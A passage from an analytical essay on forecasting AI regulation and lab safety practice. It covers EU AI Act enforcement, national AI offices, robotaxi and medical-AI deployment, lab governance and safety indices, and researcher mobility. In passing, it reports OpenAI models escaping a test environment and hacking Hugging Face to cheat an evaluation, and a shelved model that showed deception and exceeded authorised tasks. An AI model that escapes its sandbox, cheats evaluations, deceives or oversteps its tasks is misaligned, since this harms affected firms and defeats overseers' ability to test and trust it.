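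The two explanations are also hard to separate because late standards gave the lobbyists their best argument. It is hard to justify making a small company follow a rule before the standards for complying with it are finished. Even the EU's data protection authorities, which objected to several of the Commission's changes, supported the general aim of addressing the implementation problems. In terms of Comin and Hobijn's model of lobbying, the late standards made it politically easier to grant what the lobbyists wanted. Industry can also contribute to the lateness, since companies help write European standards and have little reason to hurry if they want a delay.

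A forecaster can use both causes without deciding which mattered more. Finding out would require comparing rules that faced heavy lobbying but had their standards ready with rules that faced little opposition but had late standards. The AI Act alone has too few parts for that comparison, but the EU has passed many product-safety laws that depend on standards.

### The rules that did take effect

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people, according to Stan's earlier article, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The New York Times later counted about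 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in 2024 that the safety and compliance units together needed at least 200 people.

Events made the first year busier than a forecaster would probably have expected from headcount. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman said of the Act, "It's not just a set of rules on paper anymore", and added that the Commission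 could recall a model in extreme cases.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open as early as December, over agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms.

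The Commission acted within weeks despite its small staff. But a letter asking for information takes little work, while a company's lawyers can contest a fine or a recall for years. Fines and recalls would therefore better test the prediction that understaffed regulators enforce weakly. A forecaster could now record the probability of a formal investigation by the end of 2026 and of a fine or sales restriction by the end of 2027, and let the staffing figures lower the second much more than the first.

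More staff would not close the gaps in what the EU AI Act covers and requires. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and the Hugging Face break-in began in such a test. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) adds that providers still partly define what "frontier" and "safe" mean, and need not disclose decisions such as when to stop testing.

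### Three AI offices

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test leading models, and neither can compel a company to cooperate. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compares the two. The European figures in this table come from Transformer's earlier article and from the descriptions of the AI Act above.

| | EU AI Office | UK AISI | US CAISI |
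|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | €46.5 million in a 2025 comparison | Almost six times CAISI's | About $15 million in 2026 |
| Staff | More than 125 in autumn 2025 | About 250 in August 2025, some 90 of them technical | Less than a third of AISI's |
| Power to compel AI companies | Yes, since August 2026 | No | No |
| Flaws credited in documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable | Not compared | Several in each | None |

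The last row refers to system cards, the reports developers publish on how they tested a model. The office with more money and people found more of the flaws mentioned in the cards, as expected if capacity matters. Neither office has legal power, so that can't explain the difference. AISI relies on the companies' goodwill for access. It can also pay more than the normal civil service rate and hire people of nearly any nationality.

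Two offices and two documents are thin evidence. CAISI's small team has a strong technical reputation, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led language model alignment research at OpenAI. But in April 2026 the White House removed the center's newly chosen leader after four days, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments. CAISI may have found flaws without being credited in any public document.

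A bill in Congress would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, and the draft of a larger bill would authorise $100 million. If either passes, researchers can check whether later system cards list more flaws found by the center than earlier cards did. This would be a better test because the budget would change while the country and most of its politics stayed the same.

Technical capacity was also a poor predictor of how far the American government would go. When the Commerce Department used export controls to block Mythos and Fable in 2026, CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision, even though CAISI is part of the department. A forecaster therefore needs to consider how much influence an office has as well as what it can find out.

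### Where robotaxis run

American states regulate driverless cars very differently, so robotaxis, unlike the AI offices, allow a comparison of one technology across dozens of legal systems. Permissive law doesn't seem to decide where companies deploy robotaxis. Waymo, the largest American operator, began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2023 but did not open to the public in Austin until March 2025, even though Texas had looser rules. A 2017 Texas law allowed driverless cars on the road without a special state permit and stopped cities from adding their own rules. California requires permits from two agencies, one for driving without a human and another for carrying paying passengers.

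Deployment also varied among permissive states. Arizona had the first public driverless service, in the Phoenix suburbs in 2020. Nebraska legalised driverless cars in 2018, but no company had brought a robotaxi service to Omaha by early 2025. Companies had commercial and technical reasons to start elsewhere, such as many taxi passengers, mild weather and nearby engineers.

Knowing state law would have helped a forecaster rule out states where robotaxis would not run, but not choose among the rest. In 2025, for example, New York still required a person at the wheel, and Waymo could only test there. California's example suggests that demanding rules need not keep a technology out, as long as agencies can process and approve applications.

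Regulators can also withdraw permission. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on freeways after several of them entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026). Waymo kept its cars running on city streets but paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, including in states whose regulators had taken no action.

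This complicates statistical comparisons that treat each state as a separate case. One agency's decision may have changed deployment everywhere, or Waymo may have stopped everywhere because the same software fault could occur on any freeway. Either way, the states' figures for freeway service in November are not independent.

The ban would also have been hard to predict from a trend in safety. Waymo reports that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers. The state reacted to particular incidents rather than to the cars' overall crash rate. A record of how often each agency has suspended permits, and what happened just before each suspension, would help forecast such decisions. It would include the 2023 suspension of Waymo's rival Cruise.

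### Approved, paid for and used

Medical AI needs permission from more than one institution. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a device, and insurers decide whether to pay when a doctor uses it. By January 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI. Judging deployment by that number would overstate it, because insurers may not pay for the use of an authorised device.

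In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (2023), Wu and colleagues searched 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for billing codes specific to medical AI. More than 500 devices already had FDA approval, but only two kinds of use had passed 10,000 claims, one for assessing coronary artery disease and one for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage. Use was concentrated in richer, metropolitan areas with academic hospitals, although FDA approval applies nationwide.

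The remaining steps can take years, even for one of the successful products. The FDA cleared IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy without a specialist reading the image, in April 2018. Doctors got a dedicated billing code for this kind of test in January 2021. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans and the country's largest insurer, set a national price for it in 2022, almost four years after the software was cleared for sale.

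Claims miss some use, however. A hospital may use its own budget to buy software that sorts urgent scans, because it saves the radiologists time, and that use won't appear on any bill. The data are also more than three years old, and the products and payment rules have changed since. Actual use is therefore higher than the claims suggest, though it would have to be much higher to match what the approvals suggest.

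A forecast that uses a single yearly chance of adoption after the technology is ready therefore combines several decisions into one number. Suppose that a regulator has a 60% chance of approving a device within three years, that insurers have a 50% chance of covering it in that time if it is approved, and that a typical hospital has a 40% chance of using it once it is covered. The chance that a typical hospital uses it is then 12%. Doubling the regulator's staff might raise the chance of approval to 80%, but the chance of use would still be only 16%. An indicator of the FDA's capacity would predict approvals fairly well but use rather badly, because the main obstacles lie with the institutions that pay.

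### Counting failures

It is easier to observe where AI runs than whether it runs safely. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that a capable, highly digital administration can absorb AI failures before the public hears of them. The title refers to ministers in imperial China who gained power over the emperor by controlling which documents reached him. A low count of AI failures in a country may therefore reflect what its government keeps from public view rather than how well it regulates.

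To look for signs of this, Niu studied ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. The outcome is whether the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports and other public sources, records any incident for a country in a given year. In simplified form, the main model is

P(i, t) = a(i) + bt + βD(i, t − 1) + controls

Here P is the probability that country i has at least one recorded incident in year t. The country effect a(i) means the estimate comes only from changes within countries, while bt is a linear time trend. D is the Online Service Index, the part of the United Nations' digital government index that scores online services from 0 to 1. Niu uses the previous year's value. The controls include income per person.

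Niu estimates β at −1.004, with a standard error of 0.498. A country whose index rises by 0.1 would be about 10 percentage points less likely to have a recorded incident the following year. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and with just ten countries, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21 points less likely to 1 point more likely. In a logistic version, the result is significant at the 5% level, and the odds of a recorded incident roughly halve for the same rise in the index. But this version can use only the six countries that had incidents in some years and none in others.

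Niu found no clear link between the index and the number of incidents per million people, and interprets this to mean that digital government affects whether any failures become visible, but not how many there are once some do. The test does not quite fit that interpretation because it is not limited to years with incidents. It uses all 80 observations, and six of the countries had years with none.

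The measure of capacity is a more serious limitation for anyone interested in AI regulators. A government can offer excellent online tax returns without employing anyone who can evaluate a language model. The index also has the two-year gaps that weakened Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues' test. And a straight-line trend can't capture a sudden jump in reporting, like the one we might expect after ChatGPT made AI a popular subject for journalists.

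Even if the association is real, capable governments may be preventing failures or keeping them quiet. Niu acknowledges that the data can't distinguish between these explanations, but points to scandals in two highly digital states. Australia's Robodebt system wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, and Dutch authorities wrongly pursued families over childcare benefits. In both cases, the harm built up for a long time before it became a national issue.

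For example, if the public learns of 10% of country A's 100 failures and half of country B's 40, the public record will show 10 failures in A and 20 in B. B will look twice as dangerous as A, even though it had fewer than half as many failures.

Regulation can change how many AI incidents are recorded. An administration that settles complaints privately will reduce the number, while a law that makes companies report incidents will increase it. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, so Europe's count may well rise because the Act is working. Counting the flaws that AISI finds raises the same problem, since a model's system card won't list such flaws if nobody examined the model.

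An outsider can calculate a crash rate for Waymo's robotaxis because American regulators require companies to report crashes and Waymo publishes how far its cars drive. Nobody publishes an equivalent rate for software that screens job applicants, such as the share of all assessed applicants that it wrongly rejected.

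## Does a lab's governance structure predict its safety practice?

AI labs decide how much to test a model, and whether to hold it back, before most regulators see it. The people with power inside a lab may therefore matter more for safety than regulators do. OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted unusual legal structures that are supposed to protect safety from commercial pressure, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are ordinary businesses or parts of them. If structure predicts practice, OpenAI and Anthropic should have different safety practices from the other three.

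### Who can stop a release

| Company | Ownership | Who chooses the directors | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26%, Microsoft 27% | The Foundation | The chief executive, or a safety committee of the Foundation |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, listed on the stock market since November 2026 | An independent trust chooses four of seven, and the founders control the vote on the other three | Management. No clear rule sends the decision to the board |
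| Google DeepMind | Part of Google | Shareholders of Google's parent company, Alphabet, where the founders hold most of the votes | Executives. No other body clearly can |
| Meta | Listed company | Shareholders, with Mark Zuckerberg holding most of the votes | Executives. The safety framework gives the board no power over it |
| xAI | Part of Elon Musk's SpaceX since February 2026 | Shareholders of SpaceX | The safety framework names nobody |

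A public benefit corporation is a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. This legal status alone may not constrain a company for long. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023 and quietly gave up the status in May 2024, but continued to describe itself as one in court.

OpenAI has the strongest formal check. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model, and then chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule a decision to release a model, even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that Delaware's attorney general also obtained a rule barring the company's directors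 from considering shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety and security questions.

The weakness of OpenAI's structure is that nearly the same people sit on the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the company. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the law professor Ellen Aprill, who thinks directors with seats on both will find it hard not to be dazzled by the potential profits. Two Foundation directors don't sit on the company's board: Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. Christiano attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

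Anthropic divides control between a trust and its founders. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees, who hold no shares in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors but has no vote on matters that go to shareholders generally. The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on those matters. The board has a safety and risk committee, but Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit requirement that management defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

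Knowledgeable readers disagree about how much power Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can stop company decisions. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He adds that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left, and that it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Two researchers scoring this structure for a forecast could reasonably choose very different numbers.

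### What happened when OpenAI's board used its power

In November 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and investors had no seats on it. OpenAI had warned them that they might never see a return. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. A forecaster who relied on the company's legal documents would have expected him to stay dismissed, because nobody outside the board had the right to reverse the decision.

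Altman returned to OpenAI four days after the board removed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The board could have kept its decision, but most of the staff might have left. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman then left the board, and Microsoft temporarily gained a non-voting seat.

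The legal documents correctly showed who could dismiss the chief executive, but not how easily the staff could move elsewhere or that one investor had the money and computers to employ them all. A forecaster could have looked up both. A useful measure of a board's power would therefore combine its legal rights with how severely staff and investors could penalize it for using them.

This episode tested a board's power over a chief executive, and only indirectly its power over safety. An independent review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. Staff who rallied to a popular leader might react differently if a board delayed one risky model.

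The restructuring of 2025 shows that investors can also change the documents. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business, which its leaders said was necessary to raise money. *The OpenAI governance transition*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that SoftBank made part of a $40 billion investment in April 2025 conditional on this change or a similar one. After public opposition, OpenAI announced in May that the nonprofit would keep control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there, then required the safety committee's power to halt releases and the other safeguards as conditions for letting the restructuring go ahead in October.

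OpenAI's restructuring gave investors ordinary shares in a conventional company, in place of one that capped their profits, and the nonprofit Foundation kept its power to appoint directors. The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake* puts the value of the Foundation's shares at about $130 billion. The shares support its charitable work, but they also give the body that is supposed to restrain the company a large financial interest in its success.

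The nonprofit's control survived partly because two state officials had the authority to refuse the deal, so it is hard to treat lab governance and regulatory capacity as separate predictors. According to Transformer, Delaware said that under the settlement only the nonprofit could appoint and remove directors. But Not For Private Gain's *November update*, written by critics of the restructuring, describes the nonprofit's right to remove them as non-exclusive. If the critics are right, someone else could remove a director who blocked a release, though only the nonprofit could choose the replacement.

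Anthropic's trust has not faced a comparable public conflict, but it did not hold its board majority just before the company went public. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust had filled only three of its four seats by early October. The other three directors were chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister and company president Daniela Amodei, and an investors' representative. If the two groups had disagreed, the chief executive would have broken the tie. The trust could have regained its majority by filling its fourth seat.

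### How researchers score safety practice

Testing whether governance structure predicts safety practice requires a measure of practice, and the AI Safety Index is the broadest. Its Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute converted the grades to numbers (4.0 for an A, 2.0 for a C, 0 for an F) and averaged them.

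| Company | Overall score | Governance | Risk assessment | Average of the five areas other than governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | C+ | 2.46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | 2.12 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C- | C+ | 2.00 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | 1.00 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | 0.54 |

The two companies with special structures come first and second, but as support for the theory this is partly circular, because the overall score includes a governance grade given partly for the structure itself. The last column leaves out governance and is calculated from the published letter grades. The order stays the same, but the gaps between the top three companies shrink. When both scores are calculated from letter grades, Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind falls from 0.60 to 0.46 points.

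The grades for risk assessment are more informative because they cover tests that companies have actually carried out, including tests by outsiders. All three leading labs received a C+, including Google DeepMind, which has no trust or nonprofit in its governance structure. The three also have similar whistleblower protection policies, which the institute scored out of 10 against 29 criteria: Anthropic received 5.7, Google 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4.

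A lab can lose marks for doing too little or for publishing too little. For example, the institute gave a zero on any whistleblowing criterion for which it had no information. It acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and that it may give too little weight to hard-to-measure qualities such as safety culture. It also keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the 0.27-point gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind is larger than the usual disagreement between two graders.

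The other main measure is whether companies kept the eight voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, which covered subjects such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked them for 16 companies. A company scored 1 on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

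OpenAI came first with 83%, the average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Each scored at least 60%, and four of them are ordinary listed companies. Inflection, also a public benefit corporation, was not among the six, although Microsoft had hired most of its staff by then. Forum membership therefore predicts these scores better than legal structure does. Wang and colleagues' yes-or-no method leaves less to the graders' judgment than the index does, but it counts undisclosed practices as failures. The average for protecting models from theft was only 17%, and a company might have good security reasons for not describing its defences.

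### How little a few companies can prove

If governance structure had no effect on safety, the two companies with special structures would still have a 1 in 36 chance, or about 3%, of taking the top two places out of nine. Their ranking therefore looks like decent evidence that structure matters. The evidence is weaker if the comparison includes only the five American labs, because the chance rises to 1 in 10.

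The calculation also assumes that the two companies are independent and differ from the others only in structure. But former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and the founders of both companies were already worried about dangerous AI. Founders like that might adopt an unusual structure and also test their models carefully, without the structure causing the testing. While the founders are in charge, a forecaster may not need to know whether the safety comes from them or from the rules they wrote, but the distinction matters a great deal after they leave.

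Companies with ordinary structures also differ widely from one another. Google DeepMind scored 2.01 in the index, while the French company Mistral scored 0.33. That gap is six times the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the distinction between special and ordinary structures can't explain any of it.

Following the same companies over time would remove some of these problems, since founders and nationality rarely change. Between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C in its first months under the new structure, and xAI's fell from D to F after SpaceX bought it. However, the grades of the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek also fell, and Meta's rose, though the index describes no change in any of their structures. The institute also added two indicators and a new expert between editions, so changes in the grading may explain some of the differences.

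Counting serious incidents would be better than grading documents, but it would also suffer from small numbers. If a typical lab had ten serious incidents a year and a good governance structure prevented one of them, the benefit would take many years to detect, because chance alone would move the yearly count by about three in either direction.

### Broken pledges, a shelved model and three dismissals

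Forecasters can also compare what each structure would have led them to expect in 2026 with what the company did. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards models need as they become more dangerous. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 replaced this with a promise to consider a pause, depending partly on competitors. One of the index's experts thought this retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

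A forecast that the trust would hold Anthropic to its pledge to pause would have been wrong. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened their commitments to pause, although the four companies have very different structures. Competition explains this shared change better than ownership does, and the race model of safety would predict it.

Anthropic could reply that a pause by one careful lab might let a less careful one take the lead. Trustees who cared only about the mission might then approve the change. This argument is serious, and it makes structure a worse predictor, because a forecaster would also have to know whether mission-minded trustees think that stopping alone makes the world safer. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down on its own.

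The structure may still have affected what remained of the policy. The index's experts judged the policy the most detailed of the frameworks and credited its provision for outside checks on whether the company follows it. Anthropic also gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model. So a special structure, or the people behind it, may predict that a company will make costly decisions on some questions, but not that it will keep a promise its rivals have dropped.

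OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits the theory better. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026, but in September *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters) said it had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up a planned product for a stated safety reason, as a forecaster might expect of a company whose nonprofit can block releases.

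But OpenAI had other reasons to hold the model back. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny because its models had broken into Hugging Face in July. An ordinary company might have done the same in that position. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how often each lab delays models for safety, including delays the press never reports.

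The dismissal of three safety researchers in October is harder to judge because the two sides disagree about what happened. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It gave no further details. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

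Korbak said he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three who were dismissed wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also feared that the company's statements about their dismissals were discouraging open disagreement about safety.

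One whistleblowing criterion in the index, which was published three months earlier, is whether a company's policy protects staff who report AI risks to outside safety bodies and regulators. Anthropic and Google received 10 out of 10 and OpenAI received 0, though OpenAI's policy did protect staff who report violations of the company's own safety framework. A forecaster trying to predict where a dispute might arise at OpenAI would have learned more from this gap in its policy than from the Foundation's power to appoint directors.

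But such a clue is easy to find in hindsight. Meta and xAI also received 0 but had no similar public dispute. If Korbak was doing assigned work, he may not have been a whistleblower as the policy defines the term. The clue is worth testing on future disputes, starting with a record of each company's policy before any dispute occurs.

### Airlines, nursing homes and nuclear plants

Other industries have enough companies for researchers to measure how money and ownership affect safety. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and other safety incidents, especially if they were small. An airline short of money may spend less on maintenance or training, and passengers can't easily see the cuts. Rose studied financial health rather than legal form, but her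 results suggest that a lab's finances may predict its future caution as well as its charter does.

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024), by Atul Gupta and colleagues, found that ownership had a clear effect in American nursing homes bought by private-equity firms, which usually aim to sell a business at a profit within several years. Simply comparing death rates would be misleading because the homes these firms owned attracted healthier patients. Gupta and colleagues therefore used how far patients lived from the nearest nursing homes with and without private-equity owners. People often choose a nursing home close by, and living near a private-equity one should not in itself make them sicker.

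Private-equity ownership raised deaths among short-stay patients by an estimated 11%, or about 111 deaths for every 100 that would otherwise have occurred. This estimate applies to patients whose choice of facility depends on distance, and may not apply to others. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also declined, which helps explain the additional deaths.

Evidence from nuclear power suggests the opposite. When American states opened their electricity markets to competition, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that had to earn their revenue in the market. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman compared changes in safety records at the reactors that were sold with changes at the others over the same years. This accounts for lasting differences between plants and for trends that affected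 all of them. Safety did not deteriorate after the sales, and on some measures it improved.

The results are compatible if safety depends on whether the owner loses money when it is poor. A reactor earns nothing while a fault keeps it shut down, so its new owners had a strong reason to prevent faults, and federal inspectors work at every plant. Frail patients can't easily judge a nursing home's care or move to another home, so an owner can cut staff without losing much income. Strong profit motives would then improve safety where failures are visible and expensive for the company, and harm it where failures are hidden or hurt others instead.

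AI labs face some risks that customers notice and others that customers never see. A model that deletes a customer's files costs its developer sales, so any lab has reason to prevent this, whoever owns it. A special governance structure should make more difference to the unseen risks, such as those from models a lab uses internally before release. The available evidence on these is not encouraging. OpenAI was the only company in the index to disclose how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it finished that testing only after a period of broad internal use. A committee with the power to halt releases offers little protection during that period.

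### Is capability the real explanation?

Perhaps labs with better models take more precautions because their models are more dangerous. A company whose model can't help anyone write a computer virus has less reason to test for that ability. The companies with the best models, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also lead the safety index. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum was associated with high scores on the White House commitments, but it is also partly a sign of having advanced models. If this explanation is right, a forecaster could predict much of a lab's safety practice from its models' benchmark scores.

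Capability trends best predict testing and restricted access. Anthropic's Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser, and the index lists it among the systems that companies thought too consequential to release without strong restrictions. No lab would have designed such restrictions for the much weaker models of 2023.

Capability is a worse predictor of commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the pattern. Pledges to pause did not become firmer as models became more dangerous, and greater capability seems to have raised the commercial cost of keeping them. All nine companies also did badly in existential safety, the area of the index that covers plans for controlling AI at least as capable as humans. The best grade was a D+, which went to two of the labs closest to building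 such systems.

Law is another rival explanation. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Even xAI, which received an F for governance, now has a framework, while DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral have none. A forecaster who only wants to predict whether a company will publish a framework might do well to check which laws apply to it, although Mistral, a European company without one, is an exception.

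Five labs are too few to separate these explanations statistically. A regression that predicts safety scores from structure and capability estimates three numbers, a coefficient for each predictor and an intercept. That leaves two degrees of freedom, so an effect would have to be more than four times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level. Adding a variable for law would leave only one degree of freedom.

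Researchers could learn more from the same companies by comparing them at equal capability instead of on the same date. They would pick a threshold, such as the ability to give a novice substantial help with a cyberattack, and record how long each lab tested its first model to cross it, who else it let test the model, and what it withheld. Labs cross the same threshold months or years apart, so the comparison would need to allow for changes in law and for what later companies had learned from earlier ones. But it would show whether Meta or xAI took the same precautions that OpenAI or Anthropic had taken earlier with an equally capable model. The outside audits that the largest American labs have promised under the White House Accord could supply some of the missing records, if the auditors publish what they find.

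## Does the movement of talent predict who catches up and who stays careful?

OpenAI's staff helped reverse the dismissal of Sam Altman by threatening to leave. Job moves are usually less dramatic, but a forecaster could use them to predict both capability and safety practice. Researchers take know-how with them when they change jobs, so movement between labs or countries may narrow gaps in capability. Safety staff may leave when a lab becomes less careful, so their departures may give early warning of shorter tests, less disclosure or hastier releases. The evidence that job moves spread know-how is much better than the evidence that departures predict safety practice.

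### Contracts that stop people moving

A non-compete clause bars employees from joining or starting a rival, usually for a year or two after they leave. In *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, Gilson (1999) compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology corridor near Boston. Massachusetts courts enforced these clauses but California courts did not, so Californian engineers could take what they had learned to a competitor or a start-up. Gilson argued that this difference helped Silicon Valley grow, but the two regions also differed in many other ways.

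An accident in Michigan allowed a better test. In 1985 the state reformed its antitrust laws and repealed a 1905 ban on non-competes, apparently without noticing, since more than twenty pages of legislative analysis did not mention them. A deliberate repeal might have been a response to engineers changing jobs more often, which would have made it hard to separate cause from effect.

Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, compared Michigan's inventors with those in states that still refused to enforce non-competes. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

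effect = (Michigan after − Michigan before) − (other states after − other states before)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the share of inventors changing jobs each year rose from 10% to 11% in Michigan and from 10% to 12% elsewhere. Although mobility rose in Michigan, the comparison suggests that the new law reduced it by 1 percentage point, or about 8%, from the 12% we would otherwise expect.

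The real effect was about the same size. *Non-compete Agreements* (Marx and Fleming) puts the relative fall in mobility at 8.1%. The fall was steeper for inventors with narrow specialities, who have fewer places to go outside their own industry. The direction is more certain than the size, because a draft of the study (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008) put the fall at 19.8% for inventors outside the car industry. The researchers counted a job change when an inventor's successive patents belonged to different employers, so they missed people who moved and never patented again.

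Later studies looked at whether know-how spreads less when people move less. *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) uses every change in state non-compete law from 1991 to 2014. After an average-sized increase in enforceability, a state's patents, weighted by citations, fell by 16–18%. Companies invested more in research, as supporters of non-competes would expect, but still produced fewer patents. The effect was twice as large for patents that drew on other firms' work. In a similar study, Reinmuth and Rockall found that patenting fell by 32% in young fields, compared with about 13% in older ones, which suggests that mobility may be especially important in AI.

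Carlino (2021) re-examined the Michigan case in *Do Non-Compete Covenants Influence State Startup Activity?* and found less harm. The new law had no clear effect on the rate of new start-ups. Patents rose overall and in mechanical engineering, the state's most important category, but fell in drugs. Michigan is only one state, with an unusual economy, so the studies of many states deserve more weight. Still, the effect may well vary by industry.

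State law may help explain why rivals catch up so quickly, but it can't explain why some leading American labs are ahead of others, because most of them are based in California. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and within about five years their company had some of the best models in the world. In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to catch up by recruiting researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million. A year later, those three labs were still ahead. Meta also had plenty of computing power, so talent and compute together were not enough for it to catch up in that time.

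### Moving to and from the United States

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* has the most widely quoted figures on movement between countries. They come from the company Zeki, which identifies leading AI authors and inventors from their research, data and models. The net flow of these people into the United States (arrivals minus departures) fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. Both figures are twelve-month averages, apparently of monthly flows.

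The report's summary describes the 89% fall since 2017, and the 80% fall in the last year alone, as a drop in the number of people moving to the United States. But its detailed section gives only net flow, which can also fall because more people leave. Fortune (2026) repeats the 89% figure and suggests that China's progress in AI may be one reason for the decline. If so, talent flows are partly a result of other countries catching up, as well as a possible cause.

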